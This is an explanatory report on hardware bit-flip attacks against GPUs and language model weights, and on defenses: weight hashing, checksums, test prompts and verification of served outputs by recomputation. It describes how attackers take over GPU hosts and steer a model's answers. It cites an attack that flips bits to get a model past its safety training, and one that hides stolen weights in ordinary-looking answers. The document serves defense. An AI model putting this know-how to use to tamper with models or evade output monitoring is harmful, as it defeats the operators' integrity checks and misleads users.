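Bits have become easier to flip as manufacturers have packed memory cells closer together. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which flipping a bit took about 139,000 openings of a row in DDR3 memory and about 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. Manufacturers responded with target row refresh, a defense that looks for rows a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbors early. It can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have repeatedly evaded it on ordinary computers.

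GPU memory seemed harder to attack than CPU memory because an attacker has fewer chances to disturb a row before the next refresh. A GPU takes about four times as long as a CPU to fetch data from memory, and GDDR6 refreshes more often than the memory in ordinary computers.

### Eight flips on an RTX A6000

Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto overcame both obstacles on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory that cloud companies also rent out. They attacked four memory banks, which are separately controlled sections of a memory chip, and produced eight bit flips, at least one in each bank.

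In their scenario, the attacker is an ordinary customer who takes turns with the victim on one GPU, as some cloud services allow. The attacker runs programs without administrator rights to find weak cells in their own memory, then gets the victim's data placed on those cells. The scenario also assumes that error-correcting code (ECC) is off.

The researchers used the flips against five image-recognition models: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3. One flipped bit lowered their accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points. On the project's website, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) describe a fall from 80% to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 categories.

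### Why one bit can matter so much

The models stored their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. This format has one sign bit s, five exponent bits that form a number E, and ten fraction bits that form a number F. Except for a few special cases, the value is

(−1)^s × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024).

For a weight of 0.5, s and F are 0 and E is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. Other flips do much less:

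| Bit flipped in a weight of 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Second exponent bit | 0.00195 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |

A flip from 0 to 1 in the top exponent bit multiplies almost any weight smaller than 1 by 65,536. A neuron typically adds up hundreds or thousands of products, one for each input, and a single weight that large can dominate the sum. The error then spreads to every later layer.

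The damage depends on the number format. Many language models use bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits, and the same flip in that format turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. Integer formats limit the damage, because a single flip in an 8-bit integer weight can change its value by at most half the format's range.

A flip at a random position has a one in 16 chance of landing on the top exponent bit, and it has to go in the right direction. The attacker therefore needs a weak cell at the right place and control over the data stored there. A successful attack is easy to notice, because a model that answers at random will fail even the simplest test. A flip that changed a language model's behavior without ruining it would be harder to spot.

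### What error correction can repair

In July 2025, NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer with a notice recommending that customers turn on ECC. GPUHammer had found that ECC stopped the attack but slowed machine-learning work on the A6000 by up to 10%, so an operator with 1,000 such cards could need about 110 more to handle the same traffic.

ECC stores a few check bits with each small piece of data, and the two together form a code word. The usual design chooses the check bits so that any two valid code words differ in at least four places, and this has three consequences:

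- After one flip, the stored word is one step from the correct code word and at least three from any other, so the hardware can safely restore it.
- After two flips, it may be equally close to several code words. The hardware knows that something is wrong but can't tell which one to restore.
- After three flips, it may be only one step from a wrong code word. The hardware then flips a fourth bit, produces valid but incorrect data, and reports a successful repair.

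NVIDIA doesn't publish the exact error-correcting code it uses. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred from experiments that the A6000 protects each 16 bytes of data with one byte of check bits, a 6.25% overhead. Detecting every double flip would require at least nine check bits per 16 bytes, so either the layout is different or a few double flips escape detection.

### Three attacks that reach the host

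In April 2026, three research groups independently published stronger attacks: GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach. All three corrupt the GPU's page tables, which record the physical memory that each program may use. A corrupted entry can give an attacker's program access to other programs' memory on the card, and from there to the host computer's memory.

Control of the host threatens model integrity more than a single damaged weight does, because it lets an attacker rewrite any number of weights.

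GDDRHammer and GeForge work only if the host's IOMMU is off. The IOMMU limits which parts of host memory a device such as a GPU can reach, and Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that it is off by default in the BIOS (startup) settings. GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on. According to the Russian magazine Xakep's *Новые Rowhammer-атаки работают против машин с видеокартами Nvidia* (2026), it exploits memory bugs in NVIDIA's driver, which runs with the highest privileges on the host. GPUBreach's developers reported the attack to NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and Microsoft in November 2025, and Google paid them a $600 reward.

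The table compares these attacks with GPUHammer and the later GPUThor, using figures from the GPUThor paper for an A6000 with ECC off.

| Attack | Flips per GB | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, 2025 | 16 | Ruined the accuracy of image models |
| GeForge, April 2026 | 18 | Control of the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach, April 2026 | 45 | Control of the host, with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer, April 2026 | 758 | Access to all host memory, with the IOMMU off |
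| GPUThor, August 2026 | 114,488 | Control of the host, with ECC on |

TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* reports an average of 129 flips per bank for GDDRHammer, compared with 94.8 in the GPUThor paper. ECC was enough to stop all four earlier attacks.

### GPUThor and the limits of ECC

GPUThor, also from the University of Toronto, disturbs the target row much more intensely than earlier GPU attacks. It also exploits the researchers' finding that target row refresh acts far less often on these cards than earlier work had assumed. The researchers attacked four banks on each of four cards for 24 hours per bank, with ECC off.

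| Card | Memory | Flips per GB | Double flips within 16 bytes | Triple flips within 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 16 GB | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 20 GB | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 24 GB | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 48 GB | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

The highest rate approaches the 550,000 flips per GB reached by a leading attack on ordinary computer memory. With ECC off, gaining control of the host through an A6000 took about 22 hours with the GPUHammer technique and just over a minute with GPUThor.

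ECC stopped the earlier attacks mainly because their flips were too sparse to land in the same code word. If weak bits are scattered at random, and p is the fraction of bits that flip, the expected number of double flips in a bank is about

N × (128 × 127 / 2) × p²,

where N is the number of code words in the bank and 128 is the number of data bits in each. A bank on the A6000 has about 8.4 million code words, and GPUThor flips about one bit in 75,000, so the formula predicts 12 double flips per bank. The researchers found 13 on average. At GPUHammer's rate, the chance of even one double flip on the whole card would be about one in 11,000.

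Because p is squared, a tenfold increase in flips produces a hundred times as many double flips. With ECC on, an attack on GPU memory can therefore go from harmless to dangerous after a seemingly ordinary improvement in technique.

The researchers counted the 387 double flips and two triple flips in the table with ECC off, so the counts are predictions of the errors ECC would have to handle. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly presents them as results with ECC on. The researchers could test ECC only on their own A6000, because the cloud company that supplied the other three cards didn't let customers turn it on.

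With ECC on, four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't correct, and one silent error, in which three bits flipped and the hardware changed a fourth. The paper's average is about one uncorrectable error an hour. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports a lower rate of 11 in a day on one bank, or about one every two hours.

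On these cards, each uncorrectable error stops every running program and leaves the GPU unusable until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues calculate that an attacker could keep a card out of service for about 5.5 hours a day if each recovery takes 18 minutes. The card also permanently replaces the affected row with one of the bank's eight spares. After the ninth such error in a bank, the card reports itself as defective. The A6000 did so within 18 hours.

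Detecting an error doesn't fully contain it either. Programs on the A6000 kept running for up to 10 milliseconds after an uncorrectable error and could use the corrupted data. The researchers used this interval to take control of the host when the IOMMU was off. The silent error gave them control even with the IOMMU on, since the card never stopped. Finding suitable weak cells without triggering a shutdown took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

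These experiments targeted page tables, and nobody appears to have changed a chosen model weight on a GPU with ECC on. That would be much harder, because the attacker would need three weak bits in the same code word, at positions where the miscorrected result usefully changed the weight. An attacker who already controlled the host could overwrite the weight directly.

### Which cards are affected

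Researchers have reported bit flips on the four cards in the table and, with GeForge, on the RTX 3060, a consumer card. Most of the evidence about each GPU model comes from a single card. The A5000's high flip rate may reflect that particular unit, or its memory supplier, as much as the model.

Lin and colleagues also tried GPUThor on 1 GB of memory on each of several other GPUs and found no flips:

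- with GDDR6: the RTX 3080 Mobile, A10, L4, L40 and the RTX Ada workstation cards
- with GDDR6X, a faster variant: the RTX 4090
- with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory in most data-center accelerators: the A30

These results are good evidence that GPUThor in its current form doesn't work on those cards, since it would have produced tens of thousands of flips in 1 GB of any vulnerable one. They don't show that the cells are immune, because the four vulnerable cards also seemed fairly safe in 2025, when the best attack found 16 flips per GB. The A10 belongs to the same chip family as the A5000 and A6000 and uses the same type of memory, so an operator can't tell from the chip family or memory type whether a card is vulnerable.

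According to the GPUThor paper, the host takeover should work on the A100, an older data-center accelerator with HBM, if someone could produce triple flips on it. The A100's ECC has the same weakness to triple flips, although the GPU is harder to shut down because it can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it. Lin and colleagues did not test GPUThor on the A100, and the GPUHammer team found no flips when it tried its own attack on one. The Next Web, citing a BleepingComputer report, makes the broader claim that, according to the researchers, the takeover could still work on the A100.

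Newer accelerators, including NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations, have extra error correction inside the memory chips. Hellstrom (2025), in *Rowhammer Is Coming For Your NVIDIA HPC Cards*, notes that it is on by default. Lin and colleagues point out that similar protection in DDR5, the current generation of ordinary computer memory, has not stopped Rowhammer, but they have no results for the newest accelerators.

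NVIDIA's advice has changed along with the attacks. Its July 2025 notice listed far more products than researchers have shown to be vulnerable, including Blackwell, Volta and Turing models, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack*. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for scientists, summarizes a second notice that NVIDIA published in August 2026. That notice names the four cards from the GPUThor paper and recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, and data-center products for work that needs more assurance. OSG warns that ECC alone is not a complete defense and that a driver update can't fully fix the problem.

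Better protection will probably require new hardware. Lin and colleagues suggest error correction that can repair several flips at once, and memory that counts how often a program opens each row. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reported that the team planned to release its GPUThor code on 15 November 2026, and the GPUBreach code was already public, so operators should assume that attackers can get both.

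### How exposed a dedicated fleet is

All of these attacks require the attacker to run their own program on the GPU, and none of the published ones works by sending prompts to a model. A company that serves one model to the public on its own machines accepts text from users but runs only its own software. If it also uses accelerators with HBM, the published techniques don't appear to work on its hardware. Such a fleet is at low risk from Rowhammer today, and an insider with access to the weight files is a much bigger concern.

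The risk increases when other code runs on the same machines. The Next Web notes that an unshared GPU can still run untrusted code from a downloaded model, a software package or an AI agent working in a sandbox. Internal jobs can also create this risk. For example, a company might let researchers run small experiments on spare capacity on A6000 servers that also serve a production model. A researcher without access to the production weights, or someone using that researcher's account, could use GPUThor to gain control of the host and replace the weights. Two-person approval for new models wouldn't prevent this, because the attack bypasses the deployment process, but running experiments on separate machines would.

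Companies that rent workstation cards by the hour are more exposed, especially if the cloud provider time-shares each card among customers. They should ask for a card and machine to themselves, and check that both ECC and the IOMMU are on. Lin and colleagues' experience shows that a customer may not be able to turn ECC on without the provider's help. Some clouds let customers turn it off.

Monitoring can reveal an attack before it succeeds. On the A6000, GPUThor found about 1,080 flipped bits for every double flip. With ECC on, most of these flips would appear as corrected errors, so an attacker searching a card for weak cells would probably cause a burst of corrections long before finding a usable error. Operators should alert on a sudden rise in corrections, because Lin and colleagues found that the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. An attacker who has already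 mapped a card's weak cells would cause far fewer corrections on returning to it, which is another reason not to put a production model on a card that strangers have recently used.

When a card reports an uncorrectable error, the operator should reset it and reload the weights from a verified copy. If untrusted code was running on the card, the operator should also rebuild the host, as it would after any suspected sabotage.

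## What a few flipped bits do to a language model, and how to detect them

An attacker who can flip bits still has to know which ones matter. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) showed this in *Bit-Flip Attack* for networks that classify images. One of them, ResNet-18, has about 93 million bits of weights when it stores each weight as an 8-bit integer. Flipping 13 carefully chosen bits cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than random guessing, while flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point. ResNet-50 has more than twice as many bits, and its accuracy collapsed after 11 chosen flips.

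Rakin and colleagues chose integer weights because floating-point weights were too easy a target. In their simulation, one flip in the top exponent bit of a randomly chosen weight was enough to ruin ResNet-18. An 8-bit integer can't grow that much, but a flip can still change it a lot. Computers store signed integers in a format called two's complement, in which the top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1:

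value = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + … + 2·b₁ + b₀

As a signed 8-bit integer, 3 is 00000011. Flipping the top bit gives 10000011, which is −128 + 2 + 1 = −125. The server computes the actual weight by multiplying this integer by a step size that the whole layer shares. If the layer's largest weight is 0.5, the step is 0.5/127, so the flip changes the weight from about 0.012 to −0.49, making it one of the largest in the layer in magnitude. Flipping the lowest bit instead would turn 3 into 2, with almost no effect.

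### Single flips in language models

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) found in *SBFA* that language models often can't tolerate a few bad weights, even though they have hundreds of times as many weights as these image networks. They tested models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With weights in the bfloat16 format, a single flip cut Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68% to zero, and Qwen3-14B's from 77% to zero. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the damaged models had probably stopped giving usable answers. Accuracy also fell on other tests, with Llama dropping from 79% to 32% on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions.

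These are worst cases. Guo and colleagues scored each model on only 100 questions and reported the best of three searches. They found only 52 bits, out of about 128 billion in Llama 3.1 8B, any one of which could push the model's MMLU score below random guessing. A random flip would hit one of them about once in 2.5 billion tries. The search examined few candidates in detail, so there may be many more, but even with a thousand times as many, a random flip would hit one about once in 2.5 million tries.

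Integer weights offered some protection. A single flip pushed accuracy below random guessing in every bfloat16 test, but in only 11 of 14 tests when Guo and colleagues could flip bits only in integer weights. The other three tests took between three and seven flips. Gemma 3 12B needed five flips to fall to 4% on MMLU.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* that flipping a bit in a real server's main memory cut the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 73.5% to zero. The flip took about 32 seconds.

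In another experiment, average accuracy was 5.2% after flips in the most dangerous group of chosen bits and 57.3% after random flips. But the paper describes flips in units of 500, so this comparison may not show what one flip does.

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) studied more typical flips in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*. They selected 64 bits with each of five existing methods for finding sensitive bits, then flipped each bit individually. The table shows how these 320 flips per model affected accuracy on 1,140 MMLU questions, relative to the undamaged model.

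| Model | Lost less than 10% of its accuracy, or none | Lost 10% to 50% | Lost 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 235 flips | 83 flips | 2 flips |
| Gemma-2-2B | 315 flips | 2 flips | 3 flips |
| Mistral-7B | 197 flips | 3 flips | 120 flips |

Most of the flips had little effect, although all came from methods designed to find damaging bits. The results also depended heavily on the method. One method accounted for 63 of the 83 moderately damaging flips in Llama-2-7B and 62 of the 120 severe ones in Mistral-7B, but did no significant damage to Gemma-2-2B. These methods normally flip several bits together, so a bit that has little effect alone may still contribute to a larger attack.

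### Does keeping the weights secret help?

Most of these attacks require a copy of the weights, which should protect a company that doesn't publish its model. The protection is weaker if the company built its model on a public one. Wang and colleagues had found sensitive bit positions in the three language models. They then flipped the bits at the same positions in models that other developers had built from those three to process images as well as text. Further training had often changed the weights, but the flips still worked. In the models based on Mistral-7B, 62 or 63 of the 64 bits from the most damaging method cut accuracy by at least half.

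In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that an attacker needs to know only the victim's architecture. They broke four models with 4-bit weights using one to 24 flips. However, they appear to have searched for bits in the same public models they then attacked, so the experiments by Wang and colleagues are better evidence that an attack can survive changes to the weights. Neither study tested a model that a developer had trained from scratch and kept secret.

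### Steering particular answers

Bit flips that change only a few answers are harder to notice than flips that make a model score zero on every test. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) tried to change a model's answers to two questions, who the first US president was and which mountain is the highest, without changing the rest of its behavior. With three or four flips, Qwen3-8B named William Henry Harrison and Mount Chimborazo. Llama 3.1 8B took 13 or 14 flips, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model took seven.

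The wrong answers had to be fairly plausible. Getting Qwen3-8B to give the less plausible answers "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" took 32 bit flips and did more damage to its other abilities.

Guo and colleagues give no scores for the undamaged models, so the side effects are hard to measure. One comparison suggests they were considerable. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, Qwen3-8B with 8-bit weights scored 48% after this attack but 68% after a different attack that flipped 50 bits. An operator who regularly ran a factual test would have a fair chance of noticing a drop that large. Guo and colleagues also cite PrisonBreak, an earlier attack that used fewer than 25 flips to get a language model past its safety training.

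The experiments differ in whether the researchers flipped bits in real memory and in how much the attacker had to know.

| Study | Flips | Where the flips happened | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues, 2019 | 11 to 17 | Simulated in software | The weights and a small sample of images |
| Guo and colleagues, 2025 | Usually 1 | Simulated in software | The weights and some test questions |
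| Yan and colleagues, 2025 | 1 | Main memory | A map of sensitive bits and a program running on the server |
| Almalky and colleagues, 2025 | 1 to 24, with 4-bit weights | Simulated in software | The architecture and a public model that shares it |
| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | 3 to 14, for plausible answers | Main memory and software, with no separate results | The weights and a program running on the same machine |
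| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | Simulated in software | The public model from which the target was built |

In their 2026 experiments, Guo and colleagues produced the real bit flips on an old computer with 8 GB of DDR3 memory. An eight-billion-parameter model in bfloat16 takes 16 GB, so at least some of the reported scores probably come from bits flipped in software.

None of these studies flipped weight bits in an accelerator's memory. On a GPU server, an attacker could probably change the weights more easily by taking control of the host, as GPUThor does.

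### Silent data corruption

Hardware can also go wrong without an attacker. In silent data corruption, a faulty chip produces a wrong result and reports no error. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a Meta analysis that found it in about one machine in 1,000. It also reports that Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes 1.4% of those interruptions to silent corruption, which is about six, or one every nine days. It also cites reports of such events every week or two during training of Google's Gemini models.

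At the Llama 3 rate, a serving fleet of 1,000 nodes with eight GPUs each would have an event about every 18 days. The true rate is probably higher, because the Llama 3 figure counts only events that someone noticed, and one bad answer among millions is easier to miss than a failed training run.

These faults mostly affect calculations, not stored weights, because the memory in data-center GPUs has error correction but much of the arithmetic logic doesn't. Tung and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, simulated the circuits of a data-center GPU, introducing one permanent defect at a time and running 63 small test programs. About 25,000 of the simulated runs silently produced wrong results, while 28,000 stopped with an error or hung. The defect therefore went undetected in nearly half of the runs it affected, though the simulation doesn't measure how often such defects occur in real chips.

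Software often screens for infinities and NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation). In the simulation, only 1.01% of the corrupted values were infinities or NaN, while 50.68% were zeros and 48.31% were ordinary-looking wrong numbers. The screen may catch more than 1% of defects in practice, because one defect can corrupt thousands of values and a single NaN among them is enough to trigger it.

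Hashing the weights wouldn't find most of these faults, because the weights can be correct while the chip multiplies them incorrectly. Running every calculation twice and comparing the results would detect the errors but double the compute, and correcting them by majority vote would triple it. Few operators would accept that overhead for every request, so they need a low-overhead check on the weights and a separate one on the computation.

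### Hashing the weights again

Once a server has loaded verified weights, the operator can hash them in accelerator memory, store the digest on another machine, and rehash the weights at regular intervals. Any flipped weight bit that persists until the next check changes the digest.

The interval determines how long a bad model can serve users. Suppose the operator checks every T minutes and a flip occurs t minutes after the last check. It goes unnoticed for T − t minutes. If the flip is equally likely at any moment, the average is

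(1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ (T − t) dt = T/2.

With a check every hour, a flip therefore serves bad output for 30 minutes on average and 60 minutes at most.

The table shows this calculation for a node that has eight GPUs, holds one terabyte of weights and produces ten answers per second. It assumes each GPU hashes 100 GB per second, roughly the speed that Gan and Ghodsi's measurements imply, so each check takes 1.25 seconds.

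| Time between checks | Average exposure | Answers sent in that time | GPU time spent on checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 12 hours | 432,000 | 0.001% |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 18,000 | 0.03% |
| Ten minutes | 5 minutes | 3,000 | 0.2% |
| One minute | 30 seconds | 300 | 2% |

Checking a fleet of 1,000 such nodes every hour would use about as much computing time as three GPUs provide, which is easy to justify. Checking every minute would take about 170 GPUs, which is harder to justify because accidental flips in protected memory should be rare.

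The 30-minute average applies to accidental bit flips. An attacker who knows the schedule can flip a bit just after a check, so that it goes undetected for the full hour. Running the check at a random moment within each hour reduces the expected exposure to at most 37.5 minutes, if the attacker can't see when the checks run.

Re-hashing checks only the weights, so it misses bit flips in the serving program or in the cached results of a conversation, which can also corrupt answers. An intruder who controls the host can falsify the result of the check, as at startup.

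### Cheaper checksums

Chance faults can be detected without a cryptographic hash. The simplest check adds up all the integer weights in a block and compares the total with a stored value. Flipping one bit changes one weight by a power of two, from 1 to 128, so the sum catches any single-bit flip.

A sum of the weights in a block stays the same if two flips cancel out, for example when one weight changes from 3 to −125 and another from −125 to 3. With 8-bit weights, two random flips in the same block cancel if they hit the same bit position (one chance in eight) in opposite directions (about one in two), so the sum misses about one pair in 16. Dividing the weights into many blocks makes this much less likely, because both flips have to land in the same block. A 32-bit cyclic redundancy check, a standard checksum for storage and networks, misses only about one in four billion random corruptions.

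The speed of a simple sum depends mainly on how fast the GPU can read its memory. At 3 TB per second, the rate that Intel's researchers cite for recent GPUs, reading 125 GB takes about 0.04 seconds, so checking every minute would use about 0.07% of GPU time instead of 2%. It would be sensible to run a checksum every minute to catch accidents and a full hash every hour to catch deliberate changes, since an attacker who controls several flips might be able to make them cancel out in the sum.

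Checking that every weight is within its layer's normal range also takes little compute. It catches the huge values that exponent flips produce, which are the most damaging accidental errors, but it misses the 2025 attack by Guo and colleagues, which keeps the altered weight within that range. For 8-bit integers, the check detects nothing if the allowed range includes every value the format can store.

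Checking all the weights already takes little time, so there is little reason to check only the most sensitive ones. Protecting only those weights makes attacks harder, but the model remains vulnerable. Almalky and colleagues found that attacks on Mistral-7B needed more flips with each round of protection. But when Guo and colleagues excluded the most vulnerable component of Llama 3.1 8B from their 2025 search, they still found 18 bits elsewhere that could each wreck the model if flipped. In their 2026 experiments, protecting Qwen3-8B's final layer raised the number of flips needed from three to 17 with 8-bit weights, but only from four to five with bfloat16 weights.

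### Error counters

Error-correcting memory already counts the errors it finds, so monitoring those counters adds almost no overhead. A rise in errors can be an early sign of a failing card or an attack, hours before a scheduled hash would detect it.

A clean error counter is weaker evidence because it can miss a triple flip that the hardware miscorrected, as happened with GPUThor. The counter also records nothing if error correction is off, and it doesn't cover faults in unprotected logic.

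### Fixed test prompts

The operator can also send each node a fixed set of prompts and compare its answers with those of a known-good copy. This tests the weights, the software and the arithmetic together, so it can catch silent corruption that re-hashing misses.

If a fault spoils a fraction f of answers, and the test prompts are a fair sample of normal use, the chance that n prompts expose it is

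1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A fault that spoils half of all answers has a 99.9% chance of showing up in ten prompts. A fault that spoils 1% of answers has a 95% chance of showing up in about 300. A short list of prompts would almost certainly miss the two altered answers in the 2026 attack by Guo and colleagues, unless it included those questions or enough factual ones to reveal the wider damage.

The operator should compare the model's answers as well as its score. Wang and colleagues found at least 14 flips in Llama-2-7B after which the model gave the same answer to more than half the questions, yet lost less than 10% of its accuracy. Most of these flips made it favor the answer "A", which is right about a quarter of the time on a multiple-choice test. Checking only for repeated answers isn't enough either, because at least 31 flips in Mistral-7B each cut accuracy by half or more without any one answer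 dominating.

Test prompts can only reveal hardware defects that they exercise. For one typical program in the simulation by Tung and colleagues, only 1,507 of 6,925 possible defect sites could affect the result. A language model exercises more of the chip than that small program, but a fixed list of prompts may still miss the same defect every time. Changing some of the prompts regularly helps, as does running the test on every GPU in the node.

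### Repair

When a node fails any of these checks, the operator should isolate it and preserve the evidence, as after a failed check at startup. If each block has its own digest, the operator can replace only the damaged block. Reloading the whole model is simpler and also replaces any damaged program data.

Before the node returns to service, the operator should also clear any cached results from earlier conversations, because the server may have computed them with the damaged weights and could reuse them after the repair.

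If the weights were intact but the test prompts failed, reloading the weights probably won't help, because the fault is more likely in the software or the chip. The operator should run the same prompts on another node with the same software. If only the original node fails, the operator should take its accelerators out of service, since a permanent defect will keep producing wrong results with any model.

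The answers already sent are harder to fix. A failed hourly hash doesn't show when the bit flipped, so every answer since the last successful check is suspect. At ten answers per second, that is up to 36,000, although on average only half came after the flip. If the operator has kept the requests, it can rerun a sample on a healthy node to estimate how much damage the flip did and decide whether to notify users.

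## Checking outputs: Anthropic's 2025 serving bugs and verification by recomputation

Some users began getting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces their complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that serve the model.

### Three faults in serving Claude

The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version with a context window of one million tokens. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got bad answers repeatedly.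 Amazon's and Google's clouds, which also offer Claude, misrouted at most 0.18% and 0.0004% of requests, respectively.

The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on Anthropic's TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might include a Thai greeting, or a program might have an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

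The third fault came from an attempt to fix a precision error. Claude chooses each token at random from the most probable candidates. On TPUs, the software calculated these probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler ran some steps in 32 bits to save time. Because of this mismatch, two parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Anthropic had used a workaround for this error since December 2024. In late August 2025, it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

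Anthropic confirmed this fault in Haiku 3.5 and believes it may also have affected some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), did not list Opus 3 until 12 September, more than two weeks after the faulty code went live. The company does not say what share of requests the second or third fault affected.

Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations and tries them on a small group of servers first, but these checks did not catch the faults. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline users were reporting partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The third fault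 was especially hard to reproduce because it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it or whether a debugging tool was on.

The postmortem doesn't say whether the weights were intact, but none of the causes it describes involves changing them. If the weights were unchanged, a digest check would have passed on every server throughout the incident. The long-context servers may have run a separately approved version of Sonnet 4, but their digests would then have matched that version's reference. A record tying each answer to a weight digest, as in the attested responses described earlier, could have revealed the misrouting only if the two versions had different weights.

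### Re-running a sample of answers

To catch faults like these, an operator has to check what the servers compute. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe a system that does this by repeating some of the work:

1. The gateway between users and the model logs each prompt and answer, along with the model version, the code version and the seed, a number that fixes the random choices.
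2. A separate, trusted server with the reference weights picks some of the logged answers at random and recomputes them.
3. The trusted server scores how far each token is from the one it would have chosen, and the security team investigates large differences.

The trusted server reads the prompt and the logged answer together in one pass and calculates, at each position, which token it would have chosen next. It doesn't generate a new answer, because a single different token would change the rest of the text. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that processing tokens this way is typically three to ten times as fast as generating them. A fleet of 1,000 servers that checked 0.1% of its answers would need at most one more server.

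Their main concern is that an intruder who controls a server could steal the weights by hiding pieces of them in ordinary-looking answers, using slightly unusual word choices. Recomputing the answers can expose this, and it can also expose a changed model, since different weights also lead to different word choices.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, explain how to score a token when the software uses a common sampling method called the Gumbel-Max trick. The model gives every possible next token i a score ℓᵢ. The software adds a random number gᵢ, which the seed determines, multiplied by the temperature T, a setting that controls how varied the answers are:

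zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

It then chooses the token with the highest total. The trusted server knows the seed, so it can compute the same totals and measure the gap between its own top token and the one in the log:

gap = (highest z) − (z of the logged token)

If the two servers chose the same token, the gap is zero. Suppose the trusted server gives "grey" a total of 5.00, "blue" 4.99 and "purple" 1.50. A logged "blue" has a gap of 0.01, which a rounding difference could explain, but a logged "purple" has a gap of 3.5, which probably means something went wrong.

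### Why two honest machines disagree

Computers round the result of every floating-point operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. For example, with three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

The order depends on the type of GPU, how the operator splits the model among GPUs, and how many requests the server is processing together. Some models also send each token through only a few of their components, and the choice of components can depend on other users' requests in the same batch. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which Qwen-3-235B received the same prompt 1,000 times, with no randomness in the sampling, and produced 80 different answers.

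The same researchers, at Thinking Machines Lab, showed that special software can remove most of this variation on one type of hardware. An operator with identical servers could then require an exact match. Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips, so it would have to allow some difference between outputs.

To set a threshold, the operator runs the approved model on every setup it considers acceptable, records the gaps, and picks a value that few honest batches exceed. Karvonen and colleagues used NVIDIA's A100 and H200 GPUs, with the model either on one GPU or split across four. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines, so most of the evidence comes from the rest.

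Deciding what counts as honest is partly a matter of judgment. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, Hugging Face's software produced an average gap of 0.06 from the vLLM reference, while a copy of the model with its weights quantized to four bits produced a smaller average gap, 0.05. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main baseline because including them would have made real quantization harder to detect.

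### Error rates

Karvonen and colleagues tested how many tokens the check needs to reliably distinguish a faulty setup from an honest one. The table gives their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models. A score of 0.5 means the check did no better than chance, and 1 means it always told the two apart. The scores count only thresholds that raise false alarms on fewer than 1% of honest batches.

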